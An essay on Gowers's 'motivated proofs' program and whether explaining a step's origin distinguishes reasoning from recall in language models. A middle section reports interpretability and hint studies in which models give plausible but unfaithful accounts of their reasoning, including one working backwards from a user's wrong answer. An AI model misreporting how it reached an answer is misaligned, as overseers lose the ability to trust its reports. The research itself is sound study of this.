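For example, to prove that x² is continuous at 3, we have to show that for every positive ε there is a positive δ such that x² is within ε of 9 whenever x is within δ of 3. A textbook might begin, "Let δ be the smaller of 1 and ε/7", without explaining where 1 and ε/7 come from. If we leave δ unspecified instead, the proof goes as follows.

1. Since x² − 9 = (x − 3)(x + 3), the distance between x² and 9 is at most δ times the size of x + 3.
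2. We need to stop x + 3 from becoming large. Any upper limit on δ will do this, and the simplest limit to try is 1.
3. If δ is at most 1, then x lies between 2 and 4, so x + 3 is less than 7 and x² is within 7δ of 9.
4. We therefore need δ to be at most 1 and at most ε/7. The largest number that meets both conditions is the smaller of the two.

A solver who is stuck can also ask a related question. They may generalise by dropping a hypothesis and checking whether the result still holds. If it does, the hypothesis wasn't needed. If it doesn't, a counterexample may show how to use the hypothesis. But Gowers wants generalisations to be purely logical, so the solver can't replace "f is twice differentiable" with "f is upper semicontinuous", a far weaker condition related to continuity. They may also specialise, but only to cases that would count as obvious choices of witness.

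### Deriving Cantor's set

Cantor's theorem is a good test of these moves because its usual proof contains one conspicuous step that appears without motivation. Let f be any function that assigns to each member of a set X a subset of X. The theorem is that at least one subset of X is not assigned to any member.

The conventional proof names the missing subset at once. Let

Y = {x : x ∉ f(x)}

which is the set of members of X that don't belong to their own assigned subset. If X = {1, 2, 3} and f assigns {1, 2} to 1, {3} to 2 and the empty set to 3, then Y = {2, 3}, which f does indeed miss. In general, suppose that f(y) = Y for some y. If y belongs to Y, then by the definition of Y it doesn't belong to f(y), which is Y. If y doesn't belong to Y, then it doesn't belong to f(y), so by the definition it does belong to Y. Both cases are impossible, so no such y exists.

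Everything after the definition is routine. To avoid the rabbit, we leave the definition blank and find out what it has to be.

1. We want a subset Y that f misses. Any subset consists of the members of X with some property, so we write Y = {x : P(x)} and leave P unspecified.
2. To show that f misses Y, we suppose that f(y) = Y for some y and look for a contradiction.
3. Two sets are equal if they have the same members. Expanding this definition, we find that for every x, x ∈ f(y) if and only if P(x).
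4. To reach a contradiction, it is enough for this to fail for one value of x. The only member of X that we have mentioned is y, so we try x = y. This gives y ∈ f(y) if and only if P(y).
5. The statement in step 4 is contradictory if P(y) is true exactly when y ∉ f(y). We know nothing else about y, so we require this of every member of X. P(x) must therefore be the property x ∉ f(x).

The set that opened the conventional proof now appears in the last line. The derivation follows *Examples of motivated proofs*, a collection on the website of Gowers's group, except that the collection's version treats the whole set Y, rather than the property P, as the unknown. The solver makes only one real choice, setting x = y, and y is the only candidate.

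The collection suggests another motivation for this proof, which is probably closer to how the theorem was discovered. It starts with the case in which X is the set of whole numbers 1, 2, 3, …. We record each subset as an endless row of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in the nth place if n belongs to the subset. We then write the rows for f(1), f(2), f(3), … underneath each other and construct a new row that differs from the first row in the first place, from the second row in the second place, and so on. The new row isn't on the list, and it represents the set of all n with n ∉ f(n). The same description makes sense for any set X, so the argument generalises. The construction of the new row, known as Cantor's diagonal argument, still needs to be motivated, and the collection includes a separate attempt to do so.

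### When a theorem counts as obvious

Unlike the proof of Cantor's theorem, most proofs rely on results from elsewhere, and the choice of a theorem can seem as unexplained as the choice of a set. Gowers (2022), in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, explores this problem using the Baire category theorem, which helps to find a single point that satisfies infinitely many conditions.

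On the number line, the theorem applies to a list of conditions, each of which holds on a dense open set. A set is dense if it has members as close as we like to every number, and open if every member has a small interval around it that lies inside the set. The theorem implies that some number satisfies every condition on the list. For example, we can list all the fractions as q₁, q₂, q₃, … and let the nth condition be x ≠ qₙ. Each condition excludes only one number, so it holds on a dense open set. The theorem therefore implies that some number isn't a fraction.

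A proof can use the Baire category theorem in two ways that Gowers regards as miracles. It might introduce the theorem from nowhere, and the theorem then turns out to be exactly what is needed. Or it might make a string of apparently pointless observations that certain sets are dense and open, until the theorem suddenly applies. The second is harder to exclude with a list of permitted moves, because every deduction in it is simple.

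In a motivated use of the theorem, the solver first notices that each condition is easy to satisfy with its own value of x, but that the problem requires one value that satisfies them all. In the solver's experience, such a value often exists if each condition holds for almost all values, in one of several technical senses. One of these is that each condition holds on a dense open set, so the solver checks whether that is true here. Strict inequalities are an encouraging sign.

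Gowers tried to turn this into a rule. He proposed that a step is allowed if the solver is trying to give the state a particular feature, exactly one result in the library would do so immediately, and the step noticeably improves the state. But he couldn't explain, from the form of the statements alone, why a target about almost all values should count as an improvement. Experienced mathematicians know that such a target often helps, but that knowledge isn't built into the program.

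One solution is to add such know-how to the library as general principles. Gowers was only slightly worried that inventing a new principle whenever a proof needed one would be cheating. He expected that an undergraduate who asked how anyone thought of using the theorem would find the explanation about almost all values convincing. This is a reasonable test, but it relies on a reader's judgment, which the list of moves was supposed to make unnecessary.

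He also considered how a user's own knowledge could introduce rabbits. If the program finds three library results that would achieve the user's stated purpose and displays them, an expert can pick the right one for reasons that never appear in the proof. Gowers suggested showing only randomly numbered options, so that the user has to try them. He accepted that a motivated proof would sometimes involve a small search like this, in which a branch is justified by leading quickly to something useful.

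### The database and its platform

On 22 September 2025, Gowers announced a plan to collect such proofs on a large scale. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* (2025) lists "Databases of Structured Motivated Proofs" among its first 29 awards. "Structured" means every entry must be built from the permitted moves. Gowers rejected the simpler option of asking mathematicians to describe how they found their proofs, partly because such accounts can reveal more about the mathematician than about why the proof could be found.

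Contributors would enter their proofs through a point-and-click interface in which they can't type. They can select expressions, press buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject suggestions that the software classifies as obvious. A contributor who wants to use 21 as a witness must therefore make 21 appear through other moves. Gowers treats this requirement as a proxy for showing where the witness came from, and also offers it as a second way to define a structured motivated proof.

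In the early prototype, a language model read a structured description of the variables, hypotheses and goals, and a long prompt explaining the moves, then carried out whichever move the user selected. The prototype didn't formally verify the results, so the user had to catch the model's mistakes. It could also hold only one question at a time, so the user couldn't leave the main problem to explore a special case. Gowers planned to give mechanical moves to conventional software and keep the language model for tasks such as suggesting an obvious theorem or the simplest example. He also hoped to build a version with Lean running in the background, so that users would produce a motivated proof and a formal one at the same time.

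The target was about 1,000 entries within two years, by September 2027. Gowers wanted proofs from many areas of mathematics, including easy arguments that are hard to motivate and difficult arguments that are easy to motivate. He considered offering prizes for proofs with especially mysterious steps. His example was Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt's solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain finite space without three of them lying on a line. Their proof uses polynomials in a way that looks like magic. They took the idea from an earlier paper by Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach, but there the polynomials appear in the first lemma without explanation, so citing that paper doesn't show how anyone thought of using them.

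Gowers hoped to have an interface ready by the end of 2025. On 31 March 2026, he demonstrated a working prototype at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge. Anand Tadipatri, a member of the group, had done most of the work on it. In his abstract, Gowers called the prototype "very preliminary" and said that it lacked many of the features it would need. He had promised a blog post with details of the moves and worked examples, but none had appeared on his blog by 12 August 2026. The platform doesn't seem to have opened to the public, and there is no sign of a published collection of entries.

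Gowers had intended the database as training material to help AI systems find harder proofs. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) wrote that language models can now prove interesting theorems without his group's insights, which removed one of the main motivations for the work. The group has had to accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for the tendency of general methods with enough computing power to beat methods based on human understanding. Gowers still thinks it is worthwhile to study how people find proofs.

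### Whether a finite list can be enough

A finite list of rules is easy to provide if proofs may include unmotivated steps. A handful of logical rules can generate every formal proof in ordinary mathematics, but one of them lets a proof introduce any witness to an existence claim, without explaining how it was found. It is hard to restrict that rule without losing the proofs that mathematicians consider natural.

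Banning typing isn't enough to achieve this. As Gowers notes, the moves also mustn't be so expressive that a user can encode an arbitrary formula in them. Suppose the interface had a button for adding 1 to a number. A user who already knew that 21 solved the quadratic could start from 0 and press it 21 times. Every press would be legal, but 21 would still appear without motivation. Removing the button, however, might prevent legitimate proofs that need to add 1.

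The group's attempts to write motivated proofs by hand show how hard it is to find the right balance. *Examples of motivated proofs* includes a proof that a network of nine points cannot have exactly three lines attached to every point. The conventional proof counts the ends of the lines. There would be 9 × 3 = 27 ends, but every line has two, so the total must be even. The motivated proof takes 94 numbered steps because it has to generate the idea of asking whether the total is odd or even. The collection notes that there may be shorter routes.

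Another entry proves that if a sequence of numbers has no upper bound, some of its terms, taken in order, tend to infinity. Most students would pick a term above 1, then a later term above 2, and so on. The group found this surprisingly hard to motivate, and the file contains several attempts. The file's motivation for Ramsey's theorem, a result about patterns in infinite networks, is incomplete. These early efforts don't prove that a suitable list of moves is impossible, but they suggest that some steps that come naturally to mathematicians are hard to express as moves.

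Gowers expects the list of permitted moves to grow. Some contributors will have a convincing explanation of an idea that the platform can't express, and the group will then have to decide whether to add a move. Its policy was to add moves only reluctantly, because otherwise the list could fill with moves that serve only to justify particular tricks.

Zhangir Azerbayev, later one of the developers of the mathematical language model Llemma, doubted from the start that lists of this kind would stop growing. In *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (2022), he compared the problem to the Hydra, because researchers who try to capture an intelligent skill in rules keep finding cases that the rules don't cover, and each new rule brings more of them. He suspected that human theorem proving follows an "illegible" algorithm, one too complicated for anyone to discover and write down. Playing Go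 well seems to need such an algorithm, and he thought mathematics was probably harder than Go. He also argued that if the method were legible, mathematicians would have worked out much of it while teaching, but students still learn mainly by doing a lot of exercises.

Azerbayev was right that machine learning would be the way to build powerful theorem provers. His argument is a weaker objection to defining motivated proofs by a list of permitted moves, because the list doesn't have to include a method for choosing among them. The rules of Go fit on a page, although nobody can write down how to play it well. Similarly, a short list of moves might be enough to record a motivated proof, even if choosing the right ones takes a mathematician or a very large neural network. Azerbayev himself expected Gowers's theoretical questions to be fruitful.

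The comparison with Go is limited, because the inventors of Go chose its rules, whereas Gowers has to discover moves that match what mathematicians already accept as natural. A list that works for first-year analysis may need more moves for graph theory and still more for algebraic geometry. If the list never stops growing, whether a proof counts as motivated will depend on which version is used.

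### ChatGPT as a judge of what is obvious

The rule that a theorem is obvious if ChatGPT suggests it early has a similar problem, because ChatGPT keeps changing. When Gowers proposed the rule in September 2025, a model's first ideas were a rough guide to what a well-read mathematician would think of. In May 2026, Gowers reported in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that the model had produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him. If a model like that spends time on a problem before it replies, its first suggestion may come from a long search. The platform would then record a theorem as obvious even though it would seem to a reader to come from nowhere.

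A model's knowledge is also much broader than a person's. Gowers wrote in August 2026 that he was confident language models have two strengths, extensive knowledge of mathematics and the ability to make a large number of unsuccessful attempts. Both make a model more likely to suggest a theorem that works, but they don't make the theorem any more obvious to a human.

Gowers acknowledged that someone might find a way of "sneaking in a rabbit" using only the moves provided, for instance if a model made a highly non-obvious suggestion that happened to work. He planned to pay moderators to check the entries and to reject proofs so routine that they contain no idea whose origin needs explaining.

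The rule can go wrong even with a weak model, because it doesn't distinguish obvious steps from famous ones, so a better-known rabbit would get through more easily. Almost any chatbot asked for a subset that f misses will probably reply with {x : x ∉ f(x)}, since that set appears in many textbooks. If the platform treated the reply as an obvious example, it would accept the step that the derivation was designed to avoid.

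The group could keep using one old model, which would stop the standard from drifting, or deny the model time to reason before answering. Neither would help with famous rabbits, the well-known steps that seem to come from nowhere, because the old model was also trained on the textbooks that contain them. Gowers's 2022 proposal doesn't depend on any model's memory. It accepts a theorem if it is the only one in the library that provides a feature the solver has asked for. This rule is much harder to apply, however, as the example of the Baire category theorem showed.

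### Proofs on which Morris and Gowers disagree

Morris's definition depends on what a typical reader with a given toolkit can work out from the text, so a proof can be motivated under one definition but not the other. In the conventional proof of Cantor's theorem, a reader who has already seen several diagonal arguments recognises the technique as soon as the set Y appears and knows what the set is for. Morris would therefore count the proof as motivated for this reader. Gowers would not, however experienced the reader, because Y is neither present in the problem nor generated by a permitted move.

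Conversely, a long run of small forward deductions can use only moves from a simple list even though nobody can see where it is heading. Morris would reject such a proof because the reader can't identify the task of each step. Gowers noticed this kind of miracle with the Baire category theorem, and he tries to exclude it by requiring that a step noticeably improve the state. In effect, this requirement adds something like Morris's notion of a task to a definition that is mainly about where steps come from.

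Gowers and Morris might also disagree about the 94-step proof about networks. It comes close to what Gowers wants, since it gives a reason for each step. But Morris assumes that readers can make only a limited effort, and a typical student might stop following the proof long before the end. She could accept a much shorter version that explained why it is worth counting the ends of the lines.

For the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the definitions nearly agree. Gowers's solver could leave α unspecified and then choose the value that makes the inequality tightest, which is an extreme case. Morris would accept this too, but only for a reader who can spot the disguised quadratic or is told about it, whereas Gowers's definition doesn't depend on the reader.

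Gowers's scheme still depends on someone's judgment. His moves rely on obvious theorems, obvious witnesses and simplest examples, so someone has to decide what counts as obvious or simplest. Gowers himself observes that an idea can seem fairly obvious to one person and not to another. ChatGPT and the moderators make these judgments in his scheme, as the typical reader does in Morris's.

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, doubts that anyone can eliminate this kind of judgment. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he proposes that mathematicians should receive academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how anyone would think of an idea. Such an explanation may start with a slightly wrong attempt, as long as its origin is relatable, and it introduces a definition only after establishing the problem it solves. Sanderson thinks "There will never be Lean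 for motivated explanations", but he doesn't see this as a fatal problem. One can ask whether it is clear where each new idea came from, and he thinks the answer is close enough to a yes or no for practical purposes.

Gowers's platform, if it works, would make that question easier to answer. Moderators could concentrate on the few moves that depend on something being obvious, instead of deciding whether a whole proof feels natural. In the derivation of Cantor's set, the main such move is choosing x = y, and y was the only member of X available to choose.

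## Does explaining a step's origin show reasoning rather than recall?

Motivated proofs are a useful test of reasoning only if a model that reasons writes better ones than a model that recites, whether the proofs are judged by a typical reader or against a list of moves. Frieder and colleagues expect this, though they call the idea speculative. Their argument needs three premises, but they state only the first and third.

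1. Most published proofs leave out where their steps came from, so a model can't supply an origin by recalling them.
2. It is hard to give a sound origin for a step without being able to derive the step.
3. A ban on unexplained witnesses limits how far a model can get by trying large numbers of candidates.

If all three hold, a model that writes good motivated proofs is probably reasoning and should do better on problems it hasn't seen.

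### Origins that are already in print

The first premise describes journal papers well, but models learn from much more than journals. Frieder and colleagues note that pre-training data also includes blogs, teaching material and question-and-answer sites. They think this material gives a weak learning signal because its quality is hard to assess and control. But a weak signal overall doesn't rule out recall on a test, since one good account of the theorem may be all a model needs to recite a step's origin.

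Famous theorems often have several published motivated proofs. The derivation of Cantor's set is on the website of Gowers's group and in the paper by Frieder and colleagues, which includes example proofs for all five of its theorems. Pólya's reconstruction of his proof of Carleman's inequality has been in print since 1949, and Steele's textbook gives another. Gowers has also posted videos in which he thinks aloud while solving competition problems.

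Frieder and colleagues want to use motivated proofs both to train models and to test them, and they suggest transcribing lectures, seminars and panel discussions to capture what papers omit. But the more of this material developers collect for training, the more easily a model can recall a step's origin instead of working it out, which weakens the test.

The premise is stronger for obscure results. Research mathematicians often pass on their methods in talks and conference conversations that are rarely recorded, so a lemma from a recent paper may have no written account of its origin. Whether anyone has recorded an explanation of the particular step therefore matters more than how often the literature explains steps in general.

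A model might also have learned a general recipe for explaining where steps come from, such as treating the witness as an unknown and solving for it. The derivations of the quadratic's solutions, of δ in the continuity proof and of Cantor's set all do this, and a model that has seen a few such derivations can try the same on a new theorem. A student who did so would deserve credit, but success on a set of theorems that all yield to one recipe is evidence of little more than the ability to use that recipe.

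### Working backwards from a remembered answer

The second premise is the crucial one, and we can examine it with an algebra example from the paper by Frieder and colleagues. A commutative ring is a system in which we can add, subtract and multiply much as we do with whole numbers. An element of the ring is nilpotent if some power of it is zero. In arithmetic modulo 8, where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 8, the number 2 is nilpotent because 2³ = 8, which leaves remainder 0.

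The theorem is that if x is nilpotent, then 1 + x has an inverse, meaning an element y with (1 + x)y = 1. The conventional proof supposes that xʳ = 0, announces that

y = 1 − x + x² − … ± xʳ⁻¹

and multiplies out to check. For x = 2 in arithmetic modulo 8, this gives y = 1 − 2 + 4 = 3, and indeed 3 × 3 = 9 leaves remainder 1.

To find y instead, we start from what we have. The only elements we know about are 1 and x, so we look for an inverse of the form a₀ + a₁x + … + aₘxᵐ, with whole-number coefficients. Multiplying by 1 + x gives

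a₀ + (a₁ + a₀)x + … + (aₘ + aₘ₋₁)xᵐ + aₘxᵐ⁺¹

and we want this to equal 1. It will if a₀ = 1, each coefficient is minus the one before it, and aₘ = 0. These conditions contradict each other, since the coefficients alternate between 1 and −1 and never reach 0. But we haven't yet used the fact that x is nilpotent. If we stop at m = r − 1, the last term contains xʳ, which is zero, so it disappears whatever aₘ is.

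A model that has memorized the formula for y could write, "Since the powers of x eventually vanish, it is natural to consider an alternating sum." This is pseudo-motivation because it doesn't explain the alternating signs. The model could also start from the fact that the formula is a combination of powers of x and work out which conditions determine the coefficients. This would give the derivation above, which is sound even though the model already had the answer.

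That reconstruction takes some mathematical skill, though less than finding y from scratch. The formula shows that y is a combination of powers of x, but a solver without it has to decide to look among such combinations. The same is true of Pólya's multipliers. It isn't hard to see that (n + 1)ⁿ makes a sum collapse once the expression is given, but finding it required thinking to look for such a sum.

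A competent grader can read a model's account of a step and check whether the derivation is sound, but can't tell from the text alone whether the model found the step that way. For their prediction about new problems, Frieder and colleagues only need to know whether the model could have derived the step without already having it, and a sound derivation is some evidence of that.

Human mathematicians would also have trouble establishing the second conclusion. Gowers recalls trying, at about age 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, which says that two positive cubes never add up to a cube. He looked at the differences between successive cubes, 7, 19, 37, 61, …, then at the differences between those, 12, 18, 24, …, and saw that they increased by 6 each time. He then found by experiment that taking repeated differences of nth powers always leads to a constant sequence in which every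 term is n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). The story is very plausible, but he warns that he reconstructed it from a few memories half a century later.

Pólya, too, offered plausible accounts of a step's origin rather than true ones, so it would be odd to hold models to a stricter standard. The test could also fail a solver who did reason. If people can forget where an idea came from within seconds, a poor account is only weak evidence that the solver was reciting.

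### What models leave out of their explanations

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They have tested this in several ways, and with each one they have found plausible but wrong explanations.

The most direct way to check whether a model's explanation matches how it reached its answer is to look inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. This explanation correctly derives 95 but doesn't describe how the model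 computed it.

Another experiment by the same group is closer to what a reciting model might do with a proof. They asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and told the model that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model couldn't calculate this cosine internally. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the answer of 4. The trace showed that it had worked backward from the user's 4, dividing by 5 to find what the cosine had to be. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

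Tracing a computation in this way is laborious, and most studies use hints instead. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that models use their chains of thought to rationalize answers they took from superficial cues in the prompt. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer systems on multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint about the answer. If a model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint probably influenced the answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

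Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem in ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, and separately asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate of such rationalization ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The researchers stress that most chains of thought are faithful, but they advise using them to catch unreliable answers, not to certify that an answer is well justified. A grader of motivated proofs would be using explanations to certify answers.

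*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing details of the prompt and checking whether the model's choice changes too. Some explanations gave a wrong cause, and some chains of thought omitted important parts of a decision, so that a reader couldn't have predicted it from them. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, interpretability tools, which examine the model's internals, gave no improvement over reading the transcript.

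It's unclear how much of this applies to long proofs. A model can add two numbers or answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so its answer may not depend on its explanation at all. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also reports experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them and found that models could still reach the correct answer. In those cases, the answer didn't depend on the full written reasoning. But a model that needs thousands of words to solve a problem has to use what it wrote earlier in order to continue.

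Some evidence suggests that models trained to reason at length are more faithful in reporting what influences their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), an earlier comparison found three such models substantially more faithful than similar models without that training, though it tested only one kind of hint, an answer suggested in the prompt. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that a model's internal draft may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user. This complicates a test of motivated proofs, because the grader normally reads the polished answer, which the model writes after it has finished searching.

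*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) challenges the second premise without examining how models reach their answers. Examiners can test people with a few well-chosen questions, which the paper calls keystone questions, because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. The paper shows that models can answer these questions correctly without having grasped the concept. Models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time but did much worse when they had to use the concepts. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a verse with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it agreed that the word didn't rhyme.

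A student who can explain why Pólya needed multipliers, and why he chose the ones he did, can probably choose multipliers for a similar inequality. Teachers have good reason to assume this about students, but nobody has established that it holds for language models. A safer test would be to ask the model to use its explanation on another problem.

### Searching first and explaining later

The third premise is about guess and check, or trying one witness after another, which works well for a model trained on many proofs. Gowers was often surprised by how easily models found an object with a demanding property, though their answers gave him the impression that they were using a technique from their training data.

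The method is easy to confuse with what Gowers calls successive approximation, in which the solver also writes down a guess that fails, but then works out why it failed and chooses the next guess to avoid that defect. For example, Pólya's first attempt at Carleman's inequality failed, but the failure led him to the multipliers. A reader of the published proof can't tell whether the solver found the witness by diagnosing failed guesses or by just discarding them.

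Requiring a model to explain a step's origin should expose this difference, but the model can search in private before it starts to write. It can test thousands of candidates in its chain of thought, keep the one that works and then construct an explanation for it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company put the cost of each solution at under $2,000, at the token prices of an existing model. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, $2,000 would buy 40 million tokens, or roughly 30 million words. That is enough for a great many failed attempts, none of which has to appear in the final proof.

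The announcement of a success also doesn't show how many times a model has claimed a proof on other problems and been wrong. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, made this point about an earlier OpenAI result.

The requirement therefore does little to limit how much a model searches, but it limits the credit the model can get for searching. A model that finds a witness by chance and can't connect it to the problem won't be able to give a sound explanation of where it came from. If the model can make the connection, it has shown the same skill as one that works backwards from a remembered answer. More computing power still helps, because a model can also search through explanations. It could draft a hundred, have a judge model score them and submit the one with the highest score. With a weak judge, this would select whichever pseudo-motivation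 scored highest.

To limit the search itself, developers would have to control how a model reaches an answer as well as the answer. In August 2026, Gowers suggested that they could train models by penalizing them for exploring too many dead ends or taking the answer from the literature, as well as rewarding them for solving the problem. He thought this might push models towards a more human way of working and help them solve different kinds of problem.

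Both penalties would be hard to apply. Pólya's attempt without multipliers was a dead end, yet it led directly to the proof, so a penalty that treated all failures alike would discourage some of the most useful ones. A developer can detect when a model looks up a paper, but it is much harder to tell when the answer comes from a paper in its training data.

People outside the companies can't even count the failed attempts. *A Modest Proposal* reports that a group of mathematicians formed to advise OpenAI has called for details of how such results are achieved. Complete records of the attempts would be better evidence of how a model found a step than any account it writes afterwards.

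### How far a good account should shift belief

These objections weaken the argument by different amounts, which we can compare using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Suppose a model has given a correct proof and then a good account of where its key step came from. The percentages in this table are invented, and each row starts from a belief of 50%.

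| Hypothesis and setting | Good account if true | Good account if false | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The model could derive the step unaided; famous theorem with published accounts | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| The model could derive the step unaided; obscure theorem with no published account | 60% | 6% | 10 | 91% |
| The same obscure theorem, with a grader who accepts some pseudo-motivation | 75% | 25% | 3 | 75% |
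| The model found the step in the way it describes; obscure theorem, capable model | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% |

The strength of the evidence depends mostly on the choice of theorem and the quality of the grading. When the theorem is obscure and the grader is strict, a good account is strong evidence that the model could have derived the step. Most of that evidence is lost if the theorem is famous or the grader is lenient. The last row stays low however good the grading is, because a capable model can often write a sound account of a step that it found in some other way.

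A poor account is less informative than a good one. With the obscure theorem and the strict grader, 40% of the answers from models that could derive the step would fail, compared with 94% from models that couldn't. The ratio is about 0.43, so a failed answer lowers a 50% belief that the model could derive the step only to 30%. An account that contradicts itself should be stronger evidence against derivation than a missing one, since people who can't remember how they found a step don't usually invent impossible reasons for it.

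Testing more theorems helps, but less than simple multiplication suggests. If the results were independent, good accounts for three obscure theorems would multiply the odds that the model is reasoning by 1,000. But a model that is good at inventing convincing stories might pass all three tests for that reason.

The ratios would also change if developers began to reward good explanations in training. Sanderson observes that mathematicians have long used proofs as a proxy for human understanding, and that this proxy loses value once machines can produce proofs without understanding. The motivated explanations he wants to reward could lose value in the same way. A model trained on thousands of graded explanations would write better ones, but it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from understanding the mathematics and how much from learning what graders like.

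University departments now face a similar problem with people. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that hiring committees should stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability and rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination. An examiner who hears a plausible explanation of where a step came from can change one of the theorem's conditions and ask what happens to the step. Graders could do the same with a model. A model that memorized its explanation may fail this test, but one that worked backwards to a real derivation should do well.

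### The open problems of 2026

When Gowers announced his database in September 2025, he expected models to plateau. He thought they would become very good at questions that a specialist with good instincts would find reasonably straightforward, but would struggle with the rest. Research problems are, almost by definition, not straightforward for specialists. He acknowledged that models would sometimes spot an easy argument that the experts had missed, and said his view might change.

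It did so within eight months, when ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a piece of PhD-level research in May 2026. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that same month, after it had been open for 80 years.

OpenAI's ten results followed at the start of August. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, which settled one of the most important questions in group theory. Another concerned colouring the lines that join a set of points, using k colours. OpenAI's model proved that the number of points needed to guarantee a triangle with all three sides the same colour grows faster than any exponential function of k. Gowers, who had once worked on the problem, hadn't necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime. A result on the equations of fluid flow came in September, hundreds more solutions in October, and the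 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

A model that can only repeat whole proofs could prove an open theorem only by repeating a proof that everyone had overlooked. These results are therefore far stronger evidence against whole-proof recall than any explanation of where a step came from could be.

A model can still recall the parts of a proof and combine them. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step in one of the ten results combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The work on fluids has a similar background. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster announced a related result he had obtained with Levent Alpöge. According to Guillen's *Happy, those able to know the causes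 of things* (2026), Buckmaster gave considerable credit to the ideas of the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Building on earlier ideas doesn't make these proofs examples of recall in the relevant sense. Ellenberg and Gijswijt also solved the cap-set problem with an idea from an earlier paper, and mathematicians still regard their proof as a triumph. Whether a proof is recall depends on who saw that the ideas belonged together, and how. The model made that connection itself in the ten results.

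It is still worth asking about recall, because the solved open problems are evidence only about particular systems and particular theorems. A small model that has never solved an open problem may have memorized plenty of textbook proofs, and even a model that has solved one can recite a proof of Cantor's theorem from memory, as most mathematicians do. But for the strongest models, it is now more useful to ask how they choose what to try than whether they can reason at all.

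### A sense of which lines are promising

In his August 2026 post, Gowers suggested that models still lacked a "nose", his term for the ability to tell when they are making progress. This ability matters because the number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of steps. If a proof needs 12 steps and there are 10 plausible options at each, there are a trillion routes to try. A solver who can rule out all but two options at each step has only 4,096.

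Gowers based this partly on his own experience with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro. When he discussed open problems with it, it often proposed approaches that seemed much less promising once he had thought about them. Its replies would also end with the claim that it had reduced his question to a narrower, more precise one. He found this encouraging until it had happened five times without obvious progress. Similarly, experts who studied AI solutions to famous problems often reported being amazed at first, then deciding that the approach wasn't especially novel and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint.

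He thought models might not develop a sense of which directions are promising on their own, partly because tidy published proofs contain few examples of fruitful and fruitless directions. Human students have the same difficulty, but they learn a lot by doing mathematics themselves. Models also have less need to be selective, because they know so much and can make so many failed attempts. Their methods might be extremely inefficient by human standards without anyone having noticed yet.

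The idea could also explain which problems models had solved. Up to August, most of their famous successes were examples or counterexamples. Gowers lists several ways of finding such objects, and thinks that some suit a well-read and tireless solver. Such a solver can try all the standard examples, choose an object at random and show that it probably works, or build one piece by piece to satisfy a list of easy conditions. Other methods need more judgment, and these also produce the most natural motivated proofs. They include leaving the object unspecified while working out the conditions it must meet, correcting a failed guess, and trying to prove the opposite and seeing where the proof fails.

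Gowers presented this as a guess, and he expected models to overcome the difficulty, probably quite soon. He said the guess is hard to test because a model's idea that seems to require deep thought may come from a similar argument in the literature, in which case a human mathematician did the thinking. He suggested experimenting with weaker models that developers had partly shielded from the literature, to see what the problems they solved had in common.

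He did name one result that would convince him, a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That solution greatly improved on the previous best bounds and used a method completely unlike anything he had thought of trying. Mathematicians then rushed to find out what else the method could do. He wanted the ideas in such a proof to be hard to find by accident and to seem "beautiful and natural" in hindsight.

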